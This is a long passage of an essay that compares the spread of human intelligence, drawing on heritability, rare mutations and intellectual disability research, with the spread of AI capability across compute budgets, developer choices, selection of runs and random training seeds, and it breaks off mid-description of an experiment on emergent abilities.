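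Both sides have claimed this result. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, argues that twin studies overestimate heritability by about a factor of two across traits. Gusev points out that the DNA estimates for reasoning scores and education fell from 48% to 61% down to 32% to 34% as the researchers corrected for ancestry and birthplace, while the estimate for height hardly changed. People in different parts of Britain differ slightly in both their DNA and their schooling, which can make an effect of schools look genetic. Nobody knows whether the final correction removes too little or too much. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, agrees that the twin estimates were almost certainly too high.

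The other side blames the test, which has 13 questions and lasts two minutes. In *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives its reliability as 0.61, which means that about 39% of the variance in scores is noise. Dividing the estimate of 0.33 by 0.61 gives a heritability of about 0.55 for the ability behind the scores. Alexander nonetheless considers the dispute unresolved. The study's estimates from relatives are also only about 60% as high as twin estimates for biomedical traits, including white blood cell count, which people hardly use to choose partners.

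Correcting for noise seems right if the question is about ability, but it doesn't remove any remaining effect of geography. A heritability anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 looks defensible. Both sides accept that the genetic part consists of very many small effects, so their dispute has little bearing on the shape of that part's distribution.

Heritability affects the shape of the IQ distribution. Suppose the genetic part of IQ is normally distributed and everything else is lopsided. With a heritability of 0.55, the total would have about 30% of the skewness (the standard measure of lopsidedness) of the non-genetic part. With a heritability of 0.3, it would have about 59%. The lower the heritability, the more the bell curve depends on environmental influences, which researchers have not been able to list one by one as they have with DNA.

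### Why harmful variants persist

If intelligence helped people to survive and raise children, natural selection should have removed the genetic variants that lower it. It hasn't, partly because new ones keep appearing. Each child has several dozen mutations that neither parent had. Most have no noticeable effect, but a few are slightly harmful.

A harmful variant settles at the frequency at which selection removes copies as fast as mutation adds them. If mutation creates it at a rate μ per generation and each copy reduces its carrier's expected number of children by a fraction s, the frequency is approximately:

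q ≈ μ / s

At a typical site, μ is about 1 in 100 million. *Is missing heritability actually missing?* treats selection as very strong when each copy of a variant reduces fitness by 1%, and very weak when each copy reduces it by 0.001%. By the formula, the first variant would account for about one copy in a million and the second for one in a thousand. When selection is this weak, chance also matters, and some slightly harmful variants drift until they are common.

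This balance can make a distribution lopsided. Suppose a trait depended on 1,000 sites, and at each site the harmful variant made up one copy in a thousand. People would carry two harmful copies on average. About 14% would carry none, the best possible number, while 5% would carry five or more. The curve would end abruptly at the top and trail off at the bottom.

Rare variants seem to contribute too little to most traits to make their distributions clearly lopsided. Wainschtein and colleagues found that variants with a frequency below 1% accounted for about 22% of the heritability they detected in DNA, averaged over 34 traits. The share was highest for education, at 43%, so some lopsidedness in mental traits would not be surprising.

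Selection has also affected the variants that influence intelligence. Savage and colleagues found that an unusually large share of the heritability lies in stretches of DNA that have changed little during evolution, which usually means that changes there are harmful. Other variants may persist because their effects are mixed. In the same study, variants associated with higher scores also tended to go with longer life and less schizophrenia, but more autism.

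### What keeps the range narrow

Human brains all have the same regions, the same kinds of cell and much the same wiring, and ordinary genetic variants adjust the details. A variant that doubled the size of the brain would probably kill its carrier or the mother, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and an adult's brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest.

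Physical measurements reflect these limits. *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (tickybob, 2025), a LessWrong post, gives the SD of the number of neurons in the human cortex as 10% to 17% of the mean. If neuron counts are roughly normal, someone 3 SDs above the mean has only 1.3 to 1.5 times the average number. Genetic evidence also suggests a link between head size and intelligence (*Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length*). But according to the LessWrong post, differences in brain volume account for only 5% to 15% of the variance in test scores, so most of the variation in ability must come from something other than size.

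Limits of this kind help Fisher's argument, though they do not produce a bell curve themselves. Almost any smooth relationship is close to a straight line over a short enough range, so small changes to a working brain may have effects that roughly add, even if large changes would not.

### The extra cases at the low end

A normal curve with an SD of 15 puts one person in 136,000 below an IQ of 35. Severe intellectual disability, which corresponds to scores in that range, affects fewer than one person in 200, but it is still far more common than the curve predicts.

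Severe intellectual disability often has a single cause with a large effect. People with Down syndrome, for example, have an extra copy of chromosome 21. *The genetics of intellectual disability* counts 399 genes that can cause disability when a child inherits two faulty copies. In many other cases the mutation is new rather than inherited. Wright (2013) reports on two studies of people with severe disability but no large disruptions to their chromosomes, which found new mutations in about half of them. Lack of oxygen at birth or an infection such as rubella during pregnancy can also do severe damage.

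In 1938 the geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed that severe intellectual disability has distinct causes, while milder disability is the low end of ordinary variation. Reichenberg and colleagues tested this with military records from Sweden and Israel, which included more than a million pairs of siblings. If a disability comes from the many small influences that shape everyone's score, the person's brothers and sisters should share some of them and score below average. If it comes from a new mutation or an accident at birth, their scores should be about average.

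The armies graded intelligence on a nine-step scale. In Sweden, the lowest step held about 3% of the population. Men with brothers in that step averaged 3.31, compared with 5.10 for all brothers, which is about halfway between their brothers' scores and the average. Much of the resemblance was genetic, since the identical twins of men in the lowest step averaged 1.96 and the fraternal twins 2.78.

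Siblings of people with severe disability, by contrast, scored close to the population average. In Sweden they averaged 5.17, slightly above the general mean. If severe disability had followed the same pattern as mild disability, siblings would have shared a little under half of the deficit. Since the deficit was at least 65 IQ points, they would have scored around 70, but they scored about 100. The Israeli siblings averaged 4.90, compared with 5.49 for the population, a gap of four or five IQ points. Reichenberg and colleagues describe both groups as indistinguishable from the population. That seems slightly too strong for Israel, where inherited causes may have played a part in some families, but the gap is still far smaller than the 30 points that the mild pattern would predict.

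Only a small minority of people with intellectual disability have severe forms. In *The origins of intellectual disability*, a commentary on a study of more than four million people, Plomin (2022) notes that 90% have mild or moderate forms, which belong to the ordinary distribution of intelligence.

The boundary between the two groups is less sharp than Penrose's proposal implies. The 2025 study that filled in missing UK Biobank scores found 26 genes in which rare variants are associated with reasoning scores in the general population, and 14 of them were already known to cause developmental disorders. Damage to the same gene can evidently disable one person and only lower another's score by a few points. The effect of such damage can also weaken with age. Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood* describes a 2026 study of 6,495 British children,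 in which the link between rare damaging variants and IQ was strongest at age four and had weakened by 16, while the link with common variants grew stronger.

Nobody has found a matching group at the top. *Genetics and intelligence differences* summarises a study of 11,000 pairs of twins in which heritability was 0.50 for the top 15% and 0.55 for the rest. *Thinking positively* reaches the same conclusion about environmental causes, but warns that a study with too few people would also find no difference. We should expect this asymmetry because a random change to a complicated organ can easily break it, but is very unlikely to improve it by 60 IQ points.

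### Do the influences really add?

Genes may interact, so that one variant matters only when another is present. Suppose that A and B are each present in half the population and that A raises a score by 2 points, but only in people who also have B. On average, each variant then adds 1 point. A formula that gives 1 point for each accounts for two-thirds of the variance, even though neither variant has any effect without the other. A well-fitting additive formula is therefore weak evidence that the biology is additive.

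A trait can follow a bell curve despite some genetic interactions. Barton shows that the infinitesimal model still holds with dominance, where the effect of one copy depends on the other copy at the same site, and cites an earlier proof that it holds with some kinds of interaction between sites. *Heritability*, an essay on the disputes in this field, argues that interactions matter a great deal for personality but probably little for IQ.

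**Correlated environments.** Children who inherit favourable variants often grow up with parents who have them too, and who may own more books and live near better schools. Researchers can separate the effects of genes and environment by comparing siblings, because chance decides which of a parent's variants each child receives. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* uses this natural experiment. Correlated advantages widen the curve, but it stays roughly normal as long as no single cause lies behind most of them. Concentrated deprivation could change its shape. If 5% of a population lost 20 IQ points to a common cause, the share scoring below 55 would nearly triple, while the middle of the curve would look almost the same.

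**Assortative mating.** People tend to have children with partners of similar education and ability, so favourable variants accumulate in some families and unfavourable ones in others. In the example with 1,000 sites, the variance within a family stays at 250, but couples' averages now differ more. If the genetic values of partners correlate at 0.2, the total variance V settles where:

V = 250 + V × (1 + 0.2) / 2

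This raises the variance from 500 to 625, and the SD from about 22 to 25. The distribution is still a bell curve, but about 1 person in 270 has more than 1,067 favourable copies, compared with 1 in 740 under random mating.

The most serious difficulty is that effects may multiply, because this concerns the choice of scale. In the comments on tickybob's post, one reader contrasted two models. In the first, ability is the sum of factors such as brain volume, the number of connections per neuron and the insulation of nerve fibres, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. This gives a normal distribution. In the second, ability is the product of these factors, so a very low value of any one makes ability very low. This gives a lognormal distribution.

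tickybob replied that intelligence tests give nearly normal results, which counts against multiplication. Another commenter objected that test publishers make the results normal. The first reader then suggested that the additive trait geneticists study might be the logarithm of a lognormal one. Nothing in the genetic evidence rules this out. Association studies generally use scores that are already close to normal, so they would find effects that add on that scale even if every variant multiplied some underlying capacity.

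This matters more when the effects are larger. Suppose each favourable copy in the example raises capacity by 0.1%. Someone 3 SDs above the mean then has 1.07 times the typical capacity and someone 3 SDs below has 0.94 times, which is almost symmetrical. If each copy raises capacity by 1%, the figures are 1.95 and 0.51, and the right tail is clearly longer. The number of favourable copies follows the same bell curve in both cases.

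The post estimates that neuron counts would need an SD of 76% of the mean to account for all differences in intelligence. On a normal curve with that SD, about 9% of people would have fewer than zero neurons, so a spread that large makes sense only if the distribution is skewed, as with the honey samples. If the true spread of capacity is closer to the 10% to 17% of actual neuron counts, adding the effects of different causes and multiplying them give similar results for nearly everyone.

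### Far beyond the observed range

If the small effects of thousands of genetic variants add up, someone with the favourable variant at every site would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. The physicist Stephen Hsu estimated that such a person might be about 100 standard deviations above average, which would correspond to an IQ of more than 1,000.

In the same model, with n sites of equal effect and two equally common variants at each, the mean is n favourable copies, the SD is √(n/2) and the maximum is 2n. The maximum is therefore √(2n) SDs above the mean, which is about 45 SDs for 1,000 sites and 100 for 5,000. With 1,000 sites, a person with every favourable copy would be about 670 IQ points above average if genes accounted for all the variation in scores, and about 470 points above if they accounted for half. The maximum is closer to the mean if the favourable variants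 are already common. If they make up 90% of the copies at each of 1,000 sites, the average person has 1,800 of the 2,000 possible favourable copies, and the maximum is only about 15 SDs above the mean.

Animal breeding gives the idea some support. Modern meat chickens reach about four times the weight of 1950s breeds at the same age, far outside the range of the earlier birds, mostly because breeders kept selecting from many genetic variants that each had a small effect. But modern chickens often have weak legs and failing hearts because the rest of the body did not keep up with the weight gain.

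The evidence that effects add comes from people in the ordinary range. In the example, all but about 8 people in a million have between 900 and 1,100 favourable copies, so even a study of everyone alive would cover little more than the middle tenth of the possible range. A relationship that looks straight there could level off or turn down beyond it. Variants that each slightly enlarge the brain or raise its energy use are harmless one at a time, but a person with all of them would still need a head small enough to fit through the birth canal and a body that could feed the brain. Even if such a person survived, an IQ of 1,000 would have no clear meaning, because nobody of similar ability would exist to rank them against.

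## Do the causes of the human curve have counterparts in how AI systems are made?

Nothing in Fisher's argument is specific to living things, so it could apply to machines too. Anyone who expects AI systems to follow a bell curve because people do is arguing by analogy, and the analogy needs five premises:

1. The ability of an AI system has many causes.
2. Each cause is small compared with all of them together.
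3. The causes are largely independent.
4. Their effects add.
5. All the systems belong to one population and come about in much the same way.

Many causes certainly affect how capable an AI system is. Whether their effects add depends on the scale used to measure capability. The premises that each effect is small, that the causes are independent, and that AI systems form a single population are mostly false.

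### How the inputs turn into performance

Developers can improve a model in four main ways: by using more compute for training, by finding better algorithms (architectures and training methods that get more out of each operation), by collecting more data or cleaning what they have, and by putting more work into the later training on good answers, human ratings and checkable tasks. Data alone can make a large difference. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several standard tests for AI systems, because its developers carefully selected and cleaned its data.

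A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its inputs grow. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give the form that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = F + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of text fragments in the training data. F is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers fit A, B, α and β to experimental results.

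Suppose α and β are both 0.3 and each fraction initially contributes 0.4 to the error. Ten times as many parameters halve the first fraction, and ten times as much data halves the second. Doing both takes 100 times the compute and cuts the removable error from 0.8 to 0.4. Using 1,000 times the compute to add parameters alone only cuts it to 0.45, because the second fraction is still 0.4. Developers therefore tend to increase parameters and data together, so even these two inputs are not independent.

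Error in predicting text is not what most people mean by ability, so Mertens and colleagues studied test scores instead. They collected results on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, for 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here C is training compute and y is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing, so y / (1 − y) is the odds of a correct answer. The last three terms stand for the progress all developers shared by the time of release, the developer's lasting advantages, and whatever else sets the model apart. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that starts at 20% would reach 36% with ten times the compute, 55% with 100 times, 73% with 1,000 times and 85% with 10,000 times.

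### Many causes, one of them huge

The model term covers many decisions, such as which documents to leave out, how fast to change the parameters and which examples to use in later training. It accounts for 47% of the variation in scores, so the many small causes that a bell curve needs could have a large combined effect. But compute alone accounts for 32%, and for 45% among the models of major developers, while no common genetic variant accounts for more than about 1% of the variance in human test scores.

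Compute looks even more dominant among the best models. Mertens and colleagues compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of their data, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The logarithm of the odds rose by 2.5 between the two. They attribute a gain of 2.9 to compute, which they think grew nearly 5,000-fold. The other terms offset part of that gain, mainly because GPT-4.5 seems to have used its compute inefficiently.

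That comparison depends on an outside estimate that training GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, put the figure at 6.4 × 10²⁵, about 60 times lower. With that figure in the same equation, compute grew about 80-fold and explains 1.5 of the 2.5 points, and GPT-4.5 no longer looks inefficient. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from the outside source, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, so the ranking of the causes probably holds even though the 5,000-fold figure is unreliable.

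Training compute varies far more between AI models than brain size does between people. The forum post *Scaling laws vs individual differences* puts the natural range of human brain volume at less than a factor of two. This fits the neuron counts in tickybob's post, which would put the middle 95% of people within a factor of 1.5 to 2 of one another. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, a model at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. By their equation, a model that scores 20% would score 24% with twice the compute and 75% with 1,321 times as much.

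The post points out that if brains obeyed a similar scaling law, differences in brain size would produce only tiny differences in ability, yet people differ a good deal. It tentatively attributes much of the variation to slightly harmful mutations, which might add noise to the brain's signals. A commenter compares people to training runs in which every setting is slightly random, the chips work at different speeds and some multiply incorrectly.

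Engineers try to eliminate the small accidental variations that give the human curve its shape. Chips of the same design do the same arithmetic, and the post's author believes that large models usually tolerate small changes in their settings. If so, small accidents matter much less in AI, and the remaining differences come more from large decisions.

### How training compute is distributed

Since compute has such a large effect on ability, the shape of its distribution should affect the shape of the distribution of ability. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated the distribution of training compute to forecast how many models would fall under laws that apply above a certain amount of it. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, which are mostly systems that set records, cost a lot, or attracted many users or citations.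 They chose not to fit a normal curve or another standard distribution because it was unclear whether any matched the data.

Instead, they looked at how each year's total training compute was split between large and small models. The split followed a simple rule:

A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of that year's largest, and A(m) is the share of total training compute used by models of that size or smaller. The exponent k was between about 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the compute, those in the next tenfold band down use 9%, and those in the band below that use 0.9%.

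A model in one band takes about ten times as much compute as a model in the band below, so ten times the compute is enough to train the same number of models. The distribution is therefore flat on a logarithmic scale rather than bell-shaped, with an abrupt edge at the largest model. Each band holds about 26% more models than the one above it if k is 0.9, and about 21% fewer if k is 1.1.

Real counts are less regular than the rule. In 2023, five models had training compute within a factor of about 3 of the largest, and the next two bands of the same width held six each, which is nearly flat. For 2020 to 2023 combined, the three bands held 17, 36 and 24 models, which is closer to a hump. The database also misses many models, mainly small ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10²³ operations, of which only 156 were notable.

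Without the logarithm, training compute is distributed extremely unequally, and Epoch AI describes the distribution as heavy-tailed. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and gave numerical estimates for 25 of them. The median was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest, for xAI's Grok-3, was 4.6 × 10²⁶, which is 18 times the median, three times the second-largest and 37% of the total for all 25 models. A normal distribution would almost never produce a value so far above the others.

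Kumar and Manning expected 77 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026 (90% range 51 to 119), 24 above 10²⁶ (12 to 38) and 2 above 10²⁷ (0 to 5). The mid-2025 count of 33 models above 10²⁵ fits their forecast, falling between their medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, plausibly between 10 and 80. The largest training run in Epoch AI's key findings is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. There may well be larger ones, since Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their most expensive models.

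When several years of models are pooled, fewer fall in the higher bands. The forecast for the end of 2026 implies 53 models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, 22 between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, and 2 above that. Each year's models may be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the upper edge keeps rising, so only the latest years contribute to the highest bands.

### The logarithmic case for a bell curve

None of this rules out a bell curve for ability, because ability need not be proportional to compute. The best argument for one starts from the fact that training compute is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes the growth in training compute to increases in all three. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

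Better algorithms multiply the result again. A method that needs half as many operations for the same performance is equivalent to doubling compute. Mertens and colleagues express all of their terms in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for such gains. The progress that developers shared over the period was equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 7.5. DeepSeek's lasting advantage over small developers was equivalent to a factor of 2.3, and Microsoft's to a factor of about 60.

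The logarithm of effective compute is therefore the sum of many influences. If performance rises steadily with that logarithm, as it does in the equation for MMLU-Pro, the central limit theorem might apply to performance after all.

Suppose developers face 20 independent choices, each with an even chance of doubling effective compute or leaving it unchanged. The number of doublings then has the same distribution as the number of heads in 20 coin flips, with a mean of 10 and an SD of 2.2. About 1 model in 780 gets at least 17 doublings, which gives it at least 128 times the effective compute of a typical model. The distribution of effective compute therefore has a long right tail. On the test, however, each doubling adds the same 0.24 to the logarithm of the odds. If a model with 10 doublings scores 50%, one with 17 scores 84% and one with 3 scores 16%, so the scores are symmetrical around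 50%.

This argument seems right, and it gives a good reason to expect AI ability to look less lopsided on a logarithmic scale than compute or cost does on an ordinary one. But taking logarithms only makes the influences add together. They can still be large or depend on one another.

### One budget behind many causes

Now suppose that half of the developers in the example are rich and use 1,000 times as much compute as the others, which is about ten more doublings. The rich developers average 20 doublings and the others average 10, and the SD within each group is still 2.2. The gap between the averages is 4.5 SDs, well over the 2 needed for two peaks. This one large cause therefore prevents a bell curve, even though the 20 small causes are still present.

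Correlated causes can also produce two peaks, even if none of them is large. Suppose all developers have equal compute, but rich ones get each of the 20 choices right 70% of the time and poor ones only 30%. Across all developers, each choice still goes right half the time, and none is worth more than one doubling. But the results cluster around 14 doublings for rich developers and 6 for poor ones, with an SD of about 2 in each group.

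Real budgets vary more smoothly than this. A rough model of them assumes that compute is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a factor of 1,000, and that AI systems also differ in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for developer and date, a system at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If efficiency is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, one SD is a factor of about 4. The logarithm of effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) then forms one broad hump, flatter on top than a normal curve and with thinner tails. About 1 system in 5,000 would be more than 3 SDs above the mean, compared with 1 in 740 on a normal curve. Someone who saw only the middle of this distribution could easily mistake it for a bell curve.

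The rough picture's assumption that compute and efficiency are independent is doubtful, because the same money pays for chips, data, researchers and experiments. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which 87 came from industry and only one from academia. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95. According to Second Thoughts' industry commentary *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend the billions that a leading model now costs.

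Higher spending doesn't reliably lead to good decisions, though. According to the same commentary, three of the five companies have not had success in return for their spending. The news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more data in its first stage of training than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, but the trend was not statistically significant, and overestimates of compute, such as the possible one for GPT-4.5, would produce the same pattern. So the correlation between budget and skill is probably weaker than in the example with 70% and 30%.

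The date of release is another common cause. According to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Two leading models released two years apart would typically differ 25-fold in compute, even if their developers were equally skilled, and the newer one would also benefit from better public methods. Human generations change far less. The Scottish children born in 1921 and in 1936 inherited their genetic variants from much the same gene pool.

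Even models from the same year are hardly one population, because companies make some of them small on purpose. OpenAI released "mini" versions of its reasoning models o1 and o3. Epoch AI thinks the mini versions took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train and the full versions took more. The mini versions cost less to run, and they score lower because OpenAI chose to make them smaller. If most companies offered one large and one small model, and chose similar sizes for each, the scores could form two peaks for commercial reasons alone.

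### Copying and selection

Children inherit a random selection of their parents' genes, whereas every AI developer can adopt a training method once somebody publishes it. Suppose that if developers all worked alone, their models' scores would be normally distributed with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. Now suppose that the developers with models below 100 catch up to 100 by copying public methods or starting from an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. The mean rises to 106 and the SD falls to about 9. Half of the models now score exactly 100, and the rest are spread above that, with fewer models at higher scores.

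In practice, developers copy only some of each other's useful methods, and not immediately. Mertens and colleagues found that some lasting differences between developers are large, whereas they would be small if every useful method spread at once. Copying should still thin out the lower tail more than the upper one, since the weakest developers have the most to gain from it.

Many models are also built directly from other models. In the same data, 770 models from a public leaderboard are modified or further trained versions of only 211 base models. If the abilities of models with the same base correlated at 0.8, the 770 would provide about as much independent information as 250 unrelated models. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, called its teacher. A popular teacher can therefore produce a cluster of models with similar strengths and gaps. Mertens and colleagues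 mention teacher models as one possible source of a developer's lasting advantage.

Selection before release changes the distribution in another way. A study of human intelligence should include everyone, but a company can make several attempts and release only the best. If the results of n independent attempts follow a normal curve, the chance that the best of them is below x is:

P(best < x) = Φ(x)ⁿ

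Here Φ(x) is the share of the normal curve below x. With a mean of 100 and an SD of 15 for single attempts, the best attempt has this distribution:

| Attempts | Mean | SD | 1st percentile | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.0 | 65 | 100 | 135 |
| 2 | 108 | 12.4 | 81 | 108 | 139 |
| 10 | 123 | 8.8 | 105 | 122 | 146 |
| 100 | 138 | 6.4 | 125 | 137 | 156 |

Keeping the best of ten raises the average by 23 points and removes nearly all results below 105. It also skews the curve to the right. The 1st percentile is 17 points below the median, while the 99th is 24 points above it. Further attempts help less, and the next 90 add only about 15 points. The SD of 15 is only an illustration, and repeated runs of the same recipe may differ far less.

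In December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs on the scale of GPT-4 each month, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Companies can't repeat their largest runs that often. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, so the same data centre could do only about one run of that size each month.

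Developers therefore use smaller experiments to choose between recipes. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it bets on a large run. Small experiments predict the final result imperfectly, which weakens the effect of selection. If their results correlate at 0.6 with those of the full run, choosing the best of ten recipes raises the final score by 14 points on average, instead of the 23 points it would with perfect prediction. The final scores then have an SD of about 13, and their curve stays close to normal. At that correlation, a developer who can afford to test 100 recipes gains about 23 points and one who can afford only two gains 5, so selection widens the gap between rich and poor developers.

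## How much do AI systems differ when training is repeated or varied at random?

Researchers can repeat an AI system's training thousands of times, which nobody can do with a child's upbringing. If they change only the random seed, the resulting models are rather like identical twins raised in the same home. If they also choose the design at random, the models are more like unrelated people. Both experiments exclude the differences in budget and release date between companies' models, so the variation they produce is the closest machine counterpart to natural variation between people.

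### One recipe, 60,000 runs

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and changed only the seed. The networks classified an average of 94.42% of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, with an SD of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. A normal curve with that SD would give a gap of about 1.3 points across that many runs.

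Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, got a similar result from 10,000 seeds, using networks that each took 30 seconds to train and test. Their mean accuracy was 90.02%, with an SD of 0.23 points and a range of 89.01% to 90.83%. The scores formed a single peak. The scores of 500 networks trained for longer had an SD of 0.20 points and also formed a single peak. Picard thought this second peak looked sharper than a normal curve but did not calculate whether it was.

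Jordan's explanation for the narrow bell is that networks with different seeds make nearly independent errors. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Each picture then acts like a coin with its own chance εᵢ of an error, and the SD of accuracy on n pictures is:

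SD = √(Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)) / n

Pictures that all networks get right, or all get wrong, add nothing to the sum. The formula predicts an SD of 0.145 points, and the observed SD was 0.149. The predicted spread is the same as if about 840 of the 10,000 pictures were decided by fair coin flips and the seed had no effect on the rest. By the central limit theorem, the total of that many independent flips is close to normally distributed, and it stays near its average because good and bad luck mostly cancel out.

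A network that scores well by luck is therefore hardly any better than the others. When Jordan split the test pictures into two halves, the top quarter of networks on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. This counts against Picard's conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better, at least for fully trained networks of this kind. Jordan estimates that the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have an SD of only 0.033 points.

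That means lasting differences between the networks account for about 5% of the variance in their test scores, while lasting differences between the Scottish children account for most of the variance in theirs. So Goertzel's suspicion that a bell curve may be mostly noise is nearly right for these networks.

This happens only after the networks have finished learning. After 4 passes through the training pictures instead of 64, the standard deviation of their scores was 0.56 points, while independent errors would give only 0.22, so some networks really were better than others at that stage.

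The bell curve also arises differently here than in Fisher's account, where each genetic variant adds its own small effect. Almost any chance difference in training seems to produce the full amount of variation. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting parameters can make networks disagree as much as changing the whole seed, though this depends on the length of training.

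*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) suggests the same for a language model with 300 million parameters. The SD of the model's final error was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources of variation were independent and added up, the SD would be about 0.0105 when both changed. Each figure comes from only five runs, so the shortfall could be chance, but it is consistent with training magnifying any small disturbance.

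### Similar scores, different rules

Networks that score similarly on familiar material can differ greatly on new material. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began with the same BERT parameters and differed only in the starting values of a small added layer and in the order of the training examples.

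On new questions of the same type as the training examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Every copy got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 questions right and the same 526 wrong. McCoy and colleagues then used questions designed to expose a shortcut, which is to treat one sentence as following from another because they contain the same words. For example, if the doctor visited the lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor. On questions like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

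The likely reason is that the training examples seldom distinguish a grammatical rule, which uses word order, from a rule of thumb that relies on shared words. If most sentences that reuse another sentence's words do follow from it, both rules give almost the same training score, and which one a copy learns depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later research found the more successful copies and the failed ones in separate regions of low training error.

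Picture classifiers show a milder form of this. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and estimated that their true accuracy had an SD of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches. A test that resembles the training data will therefore make repeated runs look more alike than they are. This matters for any comparison with humans, because coping with unfamiliar problems is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

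### Skills that some runs learn and others miss

AI researchers call abilities emergent when they seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked whether chance could explain some of these jumps. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task feasible, they had the networks write the answers backwards and gave them hints about which digits belonged together.

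The smallest networks all failed on the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, the results split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group, and the high-accuracy group grew as the networks did. Networks with a single layer never learned the longer numbers at any width tested. With three layers, some seeds did very well, but success became the usual result only at larger sizes. Success therefore seems to require a minimum size, but that minimum can be well below the size at which a typical run succeeds.

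Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it got more than 20% of the longer sums right. Above the minimum size, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. In a simplified example, suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes. Two laboratories each train one model per size.

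| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average of many runs | 13.5% | 30.5% | 47.5% | 64.5% | 81.5% |
| Laboratory A | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Laboratory B | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% | 90% |

Nothing special happens at any of the five sizes, yet Laboratory A would report a sudden breakthrough at the third size, and Laboratory B would see the ability appear, disappear and return. With these chances, about 57% of laboratories would see one clean jump, though not all at the same size, and 41% would see the score fall at least once as their models grew.

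Other researchers have argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady progress look sudden. If a 40-digit answer counts as wrong whenever a single digit is wrong, a model that gets each digit right 90% of the time will give a perfect answer only 1.5% of the time, while a model that gets each digit right 99% of the time will do so 67% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues tested this objection by measuring the model's error on the worst digit of each answer, a continuous quantity with no pass mark. The results still formed two groups, so harsh marking doesn't explain this case of emergence, though it may explain others.

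Training large language models hundreds of times would have cost too much, so the researchers instead started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and replaced part of its final layers with random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

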